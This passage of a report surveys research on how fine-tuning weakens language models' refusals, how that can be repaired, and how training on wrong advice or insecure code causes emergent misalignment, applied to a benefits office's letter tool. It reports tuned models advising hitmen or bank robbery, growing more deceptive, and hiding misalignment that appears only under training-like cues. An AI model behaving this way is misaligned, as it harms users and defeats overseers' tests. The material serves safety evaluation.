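The measured loss of refusals depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the model after every epoch on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Fine-tuning substantially raised the non-refusal rate in every case, but the rate varied between seeds. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model answered 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

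Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the average non-refusal rate of the tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. One tuned model refused a request to write abuse aimed at foreign students on one attempt and complied on another.

Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its non-refusal rate rose far less than with the original answers, and on the Dolly questions it fell after the first epoch. The main cause seems to be unfamiliar content or style in the training answers rather than updating the weights. An office might preserve more refusals by having the parent model redraft the office's archive letters before training, with officers checking the facts, but this experiment covered only general questions.

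A supplier's safeguards can reverse the result. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, the tuned models answered fewer harmful requests on average than the original. According to the training log, OpenAI had checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it. But some of the tuned models' harmful answers were more abusive than anything the original model had written.

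The conclusion can also depend on which test is used. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their tuned models on 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave far fewer harmful answers than before on one collection, SORRY-Bench, but more on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Harmful answers generally increased during the first two epochs and then declined. For both of their 8-billion-parameter models, the average rate after five epochs was about the same as before tuning. In Fraser and colleagues' results, by contrast, the rate rose or stayed high as training continued.

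Fraser and colleagues counted answers that complied with a request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a safety classifier judged harmful. These measures differ somewhat because a model can respond to a harmful request with a warning or safe general information, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

### Training and testing in nine languages

Many benefits offices write to claimants in more than one language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. They used a language model to write 1,000 harmless questions and answers, checked them by hand, and translated them into eight other languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Irish. They then used LoRA adapters to fine-tune six models with 0.6 to 4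 billion weights. They tested 357 models in total, including the originals, repeated runs and variations. Native speakers checked the translations of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

The results for the three smallest models appear below, as percentages of harmful requests answered. The constant α/r in the LoRA equation, which multiplies the adapter's effect, was 2 in the "gentle" setting and 8 in the "strong" one.

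| Model and training language | English requests: parent | Gentle | Strong | Requests in training language: parent | Gentle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B, Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
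| Llama 3.2 1B, Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless content made Gemma much less safe and Qwen apparently safer. However, the tuned Qwen models also answered fewer harmless requests, so they may have answered fewer harmful ones because of general damage rather than better judgment.

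Testing only in English could miss a large drop in refusals in other languages. When the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was trained in English, its refusals of harmful English requests barely changed. When it was trained in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model. An office that trains a model on Spanish letters should therefore test refusals in both Spanish and English.

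Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training had moved a safety direction, similar to the refusal direction, inside each model. In the two Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in harmful answers, but in the 4-billion-weight Gemma and Qwen models, small movements went with more refusals. English training moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet it often left their behavior closest to the parent model's. Movement of this direction may help explain why tuned models refuse less, but an office could not measure it instead of testing the model.

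### Health, law and finance

Paramkusham's study is closer to office work because its training data comes from professional fields. It covers every combination of three small models, three fields, two versions of the training data, four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. The healthcare data consists of medical exam and research questions. The legal data covers court holdings and contract clauses, and the finance data combines general questions with statements to label as positive, negative or neutral.

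In the second version of the data, each example had a 60% chance of gaining a misleading statement, and those examples also had other alterations, such as reordered answer options. After training, Paramkusham sent each model 200 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. TinyLlama 1B answered all of them even before fine-tuning, so it had no refusals to lose. The other two models had undergone safety training. After ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter, their average non-refusal rates were as follows:

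| Model and field | Parent | Ordinary data | Misleading data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 1.5% | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B, law | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, finance | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 8.5% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, law | 8.5% | 10.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, finance | 8.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% |

The rate rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by an average of 3.3 points across all 12. Misleading data had no consistent effect. Legal training changed the rate by less than 2 points, or about three requests in 200. That small change may be weak evidence about legal text in general, because the training cut off every example at 512 tokens. Many court and contract texts are longer, so some examples may have lost their answers.

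Paramkusham also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma's score fell from 53.1% to 46.2% after healthcare training and to 47.5% after finance training. Llama's score fell from 43.4% to 40.8% after healthcare training but rose to 45.6% after either legal or finance training. Finance training raised Gemma's non-refusal rate by only 2.8 points, so an office that tested only refusals could have missed Gemma's 5.6-point drop on TruthfulQA.

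The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported that legal training raised Llama's non-refusal rate from 13.0% to 70.2%. Most of that rise came from a scoring error. The scoring software searched the first 600 characters of each answer for refusal phrases but recognized only straight apostrophes. After legal training, Llama often wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes, so the software counted those refusals as harmful answers. When Paramkusham corrected the software and rescored the same answers, the rates for the three runs fell from 84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5% to 10.5%, 12.0% and 8.0%. The revised paper has two concluding sections, and the second still repeats the old figures.

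Reading a few dozen of the supposedly harmful answers would have exposed the fault. The corrected software still counts a meaningless answer as a non-refusal and misses any refusal that uses none of its 24 phrases.

The increases are much smaller than the largest ones in the nine-language experiment, probably because the models, training data and tests differ. Gemma 3 1B answered 30.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests before any fine-tuning, while Gemma-2 2B answered only 1.5% of the HarmBench requests. Gentler training is probably not the reason. Hawkins and colleagues describe the strength of LoRA training by multiplying the learning rate by α/r, and their strong setting and Paramkusham's setting both come to 0.0004.

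Other medical results are mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports larger losses in a bigger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary LoRA training on either medical exam questions or general instructions substantially weakened the model's refusals, and refusal rates after the general instructions were only 61–66%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several medical models with their parents. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Overall, medical training brought no significant safety benefit.

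### Safety instructions when the model is in use

The easiest remedy is to give the model a standing instruction to answer safely. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that the instruction worked best when they left it out of the training examples and added it only when the model was in use. They tested this with 400 harmful requests from categories in which tuned models had done badly. The table shows the percentage of answers to which GPT-4 gave its highest harm rating.

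| Model and training data | No safety instruction | In training and use | In use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, school mathematics | 11.0 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical questions | 3.1 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, general instructions | 36.3 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, school mathematics | 22.8 | 27.0 | 4.5 |

This result is surprising because most machine learning advice is to make training resemble use as closely as possible. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to comply in whatever setting it saw during training. If every training example pairs the safety instruction with a helpful answer, the model learns to comply when the instruction is present. Leaving the instruction out of training avoids this.

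The mismatch reduced performance somewhat. On mathematics, the Llama model solved 30.0% of problems when the instruction was present only in use, compared with 33.5% when it was present in both training and use. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by less than a percentage point. Lyu and colleagues also tested whether stopping Llama's mathematics training early would give the same protection, but the ordinary methods were less safe at every stopping point.

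A benefits office could try this remedy in an afternoon. It would train the model on case files and letters alone. Then, when staff use the model, it would add an instruction not to write false or unlawful letters. But the models in these trials date from 2023, so the office would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

### Safety examples in the training data

Another common remedy is to mix harmful requests and suitable refusals into the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues tried this when tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Without these safety examples, 31.8% of the tuned model's answers got the worst rating. Adding 250 examples reduced the share to 21.8%, 500 reduced it to 19.7%, and 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%, so more examples did not keep helping. All three shares were well above the 5.5% measured before tuning.

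The kind of fine-tuning example seems to matter more than the number. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 harmless examples of summarizing, coding, translation or classification. They then sent each model about 50 harmful requests in each of four forms, such as writing a text or translating one. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request to write a text but answered 80% of those that asked it to classify something.

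Ordinary safety examples, which ask for harmful texts, were less effective against other forms of harmful request than examples covering all four forms. After translation training, the Llama model answered 98% of the harmful translation requests. Adding ordinary safety examples equal to 20% of the training data left that figure at 98%, while adding examples covering all four forms lowered it to 35%. After classification training, the model answered 87% of harmful classification requests without safety examples, 42% with ordinary ones and 16% with ones covering all four forms.

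The matched examples made models somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. The share of harmless requests answered usually changed by 4 points or less, but it fell by about 12 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash after both summarizing and translation training.

None of the tuned models in this experiment answered more than 4% of the harmful requests to write a text, which is reassuring for a tool that only drafts letters. However, there were only 50 such requests, and none asked for a benefits letter.

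Paramkusham's three safety strategies show how easily this kind of remedy can fail. All three used HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. Most of the chosen answers are helpful replies to harmless questions, and few are refusals. A safety adapter trained on these answers, without any healthcare, legal or finance data, raised Gemma's non-refusal rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

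The first strategy mixed these answers into the field's training data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the average non-refusal rate of the two safety-trained models by 9.6 points, and Gemma's rate on healthcare by 44.7 points. Three runs of Gemma on finance that differed only in their random seeds had non-refusal rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. The mixed runs also used far more legal and finance examples than the ordinary ones, so the added answers may not be the only cause of the increase.

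The second strategy applied preference training (DPO) after ordinary fine-tuning and changed almost nothing. The DPO loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693 when a model has learned no preference. In Paramkusham's training logs, the loss stays at about 0.693 throughout, so the models barely learned to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. The training run appears to have failed, so the result is weak evidence of what DPO can do.

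The third strategy added half of the safety adapter to the adapter for each field. If B₁A₁ is the field adapter and B₂A₂ the safety adapter, the intended change to the weights, leaving out scaling constants, is

B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂.

The first version of the study combined the parts separately before multiplying them:

(B₁ + ½B₂)(A₁ + ½A₂) = B₁A₁ + ½B₁A₂ + ½B₂A₁ + ¼B₂A₂

This incorrect merge gives the safety adapter half its intended weight, adds two products that neither adapter learned, and raised the non-refusal rate by 9.1 points on average. With the correct merge, the increase was only 1.3 points, but Gemma lost a further 3.8 points on TruthfulQA. None of the strategies made the safety-trained models safer on average.

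An office that mixes safety examples into its training data should therefore write them in the same form as its own work. One example could contain a complete file and an instruction to deny the claim for a false reason, with a refusal as the target answer. A companion example could contain a file with real evidence of fraud, with a proper denial letter as the target. Without the companion example, the model might learn to refuse to write any letter that mentions fraud.

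### Gentler training

Gentler training usually reduces the loss of refusals but does not prevent it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama at the recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and updated its weights after every 128 examples. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. After English training, Hawkins and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B's harmful answers to English requests rose by 14 points under the gentle setting, compared with 35 under the strong one. After Hindi training, however, the gentle setting left the model slightly less safe on Hindi requests than the strong one did.

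Safe LoRA goes further by changing the adapter after training. It compares the parent model with an earlier version that had no safety training and treats the difference between their weights as a guide to what safety training changed. Where the adapter points too far away from this difference, the method adjusts it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this could work very well or quite badly:

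| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA: accuracy | Harmful answers | Safe LoRA: accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 8B, science questions | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 72.8% | 8.5% | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen 8B, science questions | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

These are the most accurate versions of each model, so an office would probably choose them. The method more than halved the Llama model's harmful answers after mathematics training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On science questions, it lowered accuracy and increased harmful answers in both 8-billion-weight models.

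### Repairing refusals after training

SPECTRA, the method that Chhabra and colleagues propose, restores refusals without further training. It calculates the refusal direction r from the parent model and adds some of it to the tuned model's weights. For a weight matrix W, the change is

W′ = W + c · r rᵀ Π W

Here c sets the strength of the repair, and Π keeps only the kinds of internal activity that harmful requests typically produce. If the matrix's original output is h, its new output is

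h′ = h + c (rᵀ Π h) · r

The factor in parentheses should be large for a harmful request, to push the model toward refusing, and close to zero for a harmless one. The office would need the weights of both models, so it could not use the method on a model whose weights the supplier keeps private.

The team applied it to five specialist models that other developers had made from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested each model with general harmful requests and with requests for harmful help in its field. To check for false refusals, they sent 1,000 harmless instructions.

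| Parent and field | General requests answered | In-field requests answered | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

Before the repair, the medical version of Llama 2 refused every harmful general request but answered 29% of the harmful medical ones, a weakness that a general safety test would have missed. Chhabra and colleagues did not report how the untuned parent models did on the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the tuned models' weakness in their own fields came from fine-tuning and how much, if any, was already there.

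False refusals rose only slightly. At the worst rate in the table, a benefits office that drafts 50,000 letters a year would get about 650 additional false refusals. But the test used general harmless instructions, and a letter about fraud or domestic violence might look more like a harmful request. The repaired Gemma finance model also lost 5 points on a reading test with yes-or-no questions.

SPECTRA's strength and other settings need adjusting for each tuned model, so an office would have to search for good values and test again after every round of fine-tuning. The evidence is also limited because it comes from older parent models, Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma 2 (2024). An office choosing a model in late 2026 would have little reason to use either, and newer models may represent refusals differently.

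### What lost refusals would cost a closed office tool

Most refusal tests are designed for public chatbots, whose users the supplier does not know. They include requests for help with violence, malware or hate speech. In the benefits office, only staff can use the drafting tool, and the office can keep a record of every request. An officer who wanted instructions for a crime could find them more easily elsewhere. Few claimants would be harmed if a tuned model became more willing to answer such requests.

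Requests that misuse the office's own work are more serious. A manager might ask the model to invent a reason for a denial, write a letter that hides the right to appeal, or reveal details from a neighbor's file. Normally the officer who checks and signs the draft is the safeguard, but this fails if that officer made the improper request. The model's refusal could then be the claimant's only protection.

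Suppose staff make 40 such requests a year. If fine-tuning raised the non-refusal rate by Paramkusham's average of 3.3 points, the model would write about one more dishonest letter a year. By comparison, weaker abstention led to 200 more wrong letters overall in the worked example on missing documents. If the tuned model resembled the Gemma finance model before its repair, it would write about 29 of the 40 letters. A single improper instruction could do far more damage if a manager put it in the standing instructions that the tool applies to every file.

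Refusal and abstention seem to share internal mechanisms, so an office that sees refusals weaken after fine-tuning should also check whether the model still asks for missing pay slips. The office should also check the archive for wrong advice, because training on such advice can make a model misbehave well beyond the subject of the advice.

The office is responsible for these checks. Qi and colleagues argue that a company that fine-tunes a model for school tutoring should invest as much in safety as the original developer did and not rely on the original model's refusals. They note that the law was unclear about who would be liable if fine-tuning accidentally removed a safeguard.

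A general refusal test is a reasonable start, but the office would learn more by testing the model with improper requests based on its own files. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest putting safety tests into the same format as the tuned model's task. Here, that means giving the model a complete case file, asking for a dishonest letter in each language the office uses, and having someone read what it writes. The test should also include requests for honest letters on the same subjects, such as a justified denial for fraud, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

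## Experiments with training data that contains wrong advice

An archive of benefits letters contains mistakes, such as an outdated income limit or a misread pay slip, and a model trained on it may repeat them. Since 2025, experiments have also found emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to give bad outputs on one narrow subject starts giving harmful answers on unrelated ones. Letters with wrong limits might likewise make the office's model generally more likely to mislead claimants. The training answers in these experiments are false or harmful, whereas the errors in the experiments on new knowledge came from training on true but unfamiliar facts.

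### Insecure code and its controls

The effect first appeared in a programming experiment released in February 2025 and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. One function, for example, copied a file and then let every user of the computer alter the copy. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming requests.

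The team then asked the tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. A tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50% of the time. One such tuned model suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband.

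The 20% figure is probably too high as a general rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the team picked the eight questions afterward because they produced interesting behavior, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls:

- Models trained on secure code for similar tasks.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests.
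- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.

None of the control models became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because it used identical code and changed only the reason for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content.

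A later result weakens this control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the version of the data with an innocent reason and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The innocent reason seems to have limited where the bad behavior appeared without preventing it.

The refusal tests from the previous section are a poor way to find this problem, because a model could pass all of them and still have it. Models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless ones.

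### Wrong advice on health, money and law

Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned, and that this happened in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

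Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) covered more fields in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail.

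GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This matters for an office because its reviewers would catch an absurd letter more easily than a subtly wrong one.

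Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. They used 5,400 examples per field, from which the data's creators had filtered out openly harmful advice. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the eight original questions after training on good and on bad advice:

| Model | Medical: good advice | Medical: bad advice | Legal: good advice | Legal: bad advice |
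|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 |

The columns for good advice are reassuring, since ordinary training on legal or medical answers did not cause the effect.

### Where the effect fails to appear

Training on insecure code did not reliably make models misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on secure and insecure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code in both training runs. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models.

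Part of that difference may come from the test, because many of its questions concern harm and safety. Those subjects are close to reckless medical advice, so the models did not have to generalize as far. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, only 7 of the 12 medical models got worse.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 training sets, reports no clear relationship. It also reports that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large change in one behavior. The increase in deception was especially consistent, and deception is probably the behavior to watch when a model writes letters about people's legal rights.

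### Features inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm. The search had three steps:

1. Measure how active each of 2.1 million features is before and after training on wrong answers, and keep the 1,000 that increased most.
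2. Add each one artificially to the original model's activity and see whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the strongest ones from the misaligned models and see whether their answers improve.

The second step, called steering, replaces the internal activity h with

h′ = h + αd,

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A negative α gives the third step.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Several other features concerned sarcasm. The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens a character who gives bad advice because this makes the wrong training answers more probable. This also strengthens the character's other habits, on the team's account.

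Steering is better evidence than a correlation because it changes the behavior directly. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. Adding just one of these features to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted had almost no effect in the three models where the team tried them.

A different explanation concerns what the model believes. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, a model released in April 2026, on wrong answers with no harmful content, about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. A mild mathematical error might give 120 × 0.90 as 110 instead of 108, while the worst answers were nonsense. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated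 questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst.

The tuned model gave wrong answers in its own words but still favored the true answers on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment is driven by this inconsistency, in which the model asserts what it internally represents as false. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since a character who knowingly says false things is dishonest, and measures of dishonesty inside the model were higher when the training data was more wrong.

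### How much wrong data it takes

The experiments so far used training sets in which every answer was bad. Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Subtly wrong health advice caused misaligned answers when it made up 25% of the data. Insecure code had to make up 75%, and even then the effect was mild. When only 5% of the data was bad, the model's answers still passed the test, but the toxic persona feature became substantially more active.

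Other mixtures also had weak effects on ordinary tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on Turner and colleagues' bad advice, mixed half and half with ordinary conversations. Only one, a Qwen model trained on financial advice, showed significant misalignment (18%).

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested fine-tuning data that was 10% to 90% wrong in code, finance, health and law. The findings for small shares are inconsistent. The effects of 10–25% wrong data are described as insignificant in the results section, but as a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in the discussion. The point labeled "100% correct" is the untuned GPT-4o rather than a model tuned on correct data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of wrong data from that of fine-tuning itself. The paper supports little beyond the conclusion that mostly wrong data is harmful.

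Low misalignment scores can be misleading when a model was trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they told the model to put its answers into a code template like those in the training data, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned after training on a mixture with 20% insecure code. With the template, some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

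In another of their experiments, the training data consisted of recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

An office's errors could be concentrated in the same way. Suppose that 600 of 6,000 archived letters are denials and that 44% of the denials are wrong, the rate that Magesh and colleagues cite for food stamp denials. If all the other letters are correct, only 264 of the 6,000 letters, or 4.4%, are wrong. But nearly half of the denials the model learns from are wrong, and any bad behavior might appear only when it drafts a denial.

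### Reversing the change with clean data

Early results suggested that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

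In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to reverse most of the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. The model may therefore have been reacting to a change of style.

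Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then did well on the standard questions, but could still give misaligned answers to prompts resembling the original programming tasks. Similarly, if an office uses a model only to write letters, and trains it on bad letters and then on clean general conversations, the model might still write bad letters even though it behaves well elsewhere.

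### Clerical errors in real files

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the wrong answers, usually on instructions to be wrong, and they make up most or all of the training set. In the advice experiments, they also consistently harm the person asking. By contrast, ordinary clerical errors are scattered among correct letters and come from people who were trying to get the answer right. Some hurt the claimant, while others lead to payments the claimant was not owed.

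The test closest to real training data suggests a much smaller risk. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on three collections of faulty human work: insecure functions from real software, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and defective questions and answers on many subjects. Some of the tuned models gave misaligned answers, but they also gave garbled ones, and training on good human data had nearly the same effect. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Similarly, Paramkusham found that misleading training data did not consistently harm refusals.

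The evidence does not show that human errors are harmless. Wang and colleagues say that their tests do not rule out real emergent misalignment from human data, especially data that is more clearly malicious. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages did. The question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing might explain the difference. An archive of case files and letters has that format, but people wrote the letters, so the risk of training on it may depend on which explanation is right.

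Some office records are much more like the training data in the experiments. The Michigan system that falsely accused people of fraud would have left an archive of automated decisions that were wrong in the same direction and harmed people. An office that trained a model on such records would have far more reason to worry than one whose officers sometimes misread a date. So would an office whose managers had pressed officers to deny valid claims.

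The mildest arithmetic errors in the experiments of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues closely resemble an officer's clerical slips. Training on them led to only 4% misaligned answers, even though every training answer was wrong. A few percent of such slips in an otherwise correct archive should have a much smaller effect. But how easily a model can detect that a letter is wrong may depend on what else is in the training example. If the input includes the regulation with the $2,250 limit, a letter that denies a claimant with $2,180 contradicts it. If the regulation is missing, little in the example shows that the letter is wrong. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters. Whether or not it does, having the regulation in the input makes the error easy for the office to find.

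Correct updates could conceivably cause misalignment too, because a changed rule contradicts the old one the model learned. The team did not test true updates, but it trained the model on false outcomes for 12 recent events. Misalignment was greater when the model still represented the true outcome internally. For 11 of the 12 events, it was lower when the training answers described a coherent world in which the false outcome had happened than when they merely asserted it. For a new income limit, this suggests using examples that explain when and why the limit changed, rather than examples that only state the new figure. The risk is probably small for an obscure allowance about which the model has no firm belief.

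### Checks on the archive

Correcting the letters before training is the safest course, since neither diluting them with correct ones nor training on clean data afterwards reliably removes the effect. A program can do much of this work by comparing the income in each file with the limit on the date of the claim and flagging every letter whose decision doesn't match the result. Staff should then look for errors with a common source, such as an outdated template, one officer or an automated system, and remove all the letters from that source if they can't correct them.

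The office can estimate how many errors remain by checking a random sample of letters. If 5% of letters were wrong, a sample of 60 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The office should sample each kind of letter separately, because an overall sample could miss errors concentrated in denials. The 25% share at which wrong health advice had an effect is not a safe limit, because internal changes appeared at 5%.

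Software that screens for harmful content cannot replace these checks. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment with false outcomes, one safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%, though both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a more specialized approach, in which a language model estimates the risk of a whole training set and flags individual examples for removal. The model is instructed to distinguish a consistent pattern from isolated errors and to take incompetence into account, both of which are necessary when vetting a model for high-stakes duties.

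Having the parent model redraft old letters may help preserve refusals, but the office should correct the decisions in them first. Otherwise the model would turn human errors into machine-written ones, the kind that caused misalignment in the experiments.

Changing the training settings can also reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default when training GPT-4o on insecure code, which reduced misalignment by 76.5% with little loss on the task. Stopping training early usually worked for code as well. But models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned well before they had learned 90% of the task, so stopping early could not prevent misalignment without also cutting the learning short.

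After training, the office can test for the effect by asking the model open questions unrelated to benefits, such as how to make money quickly or what to do about a difficult spouse. It should ask each question twice, once plainly and once laid out like a case file with a request for a letter, because the second form is more likely to expose a fault left by the training data. Asking the same questions of a version trained only on letters that staff have checked would show whether errors in the archive caused the fault.

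## Trials of retrieval grounding

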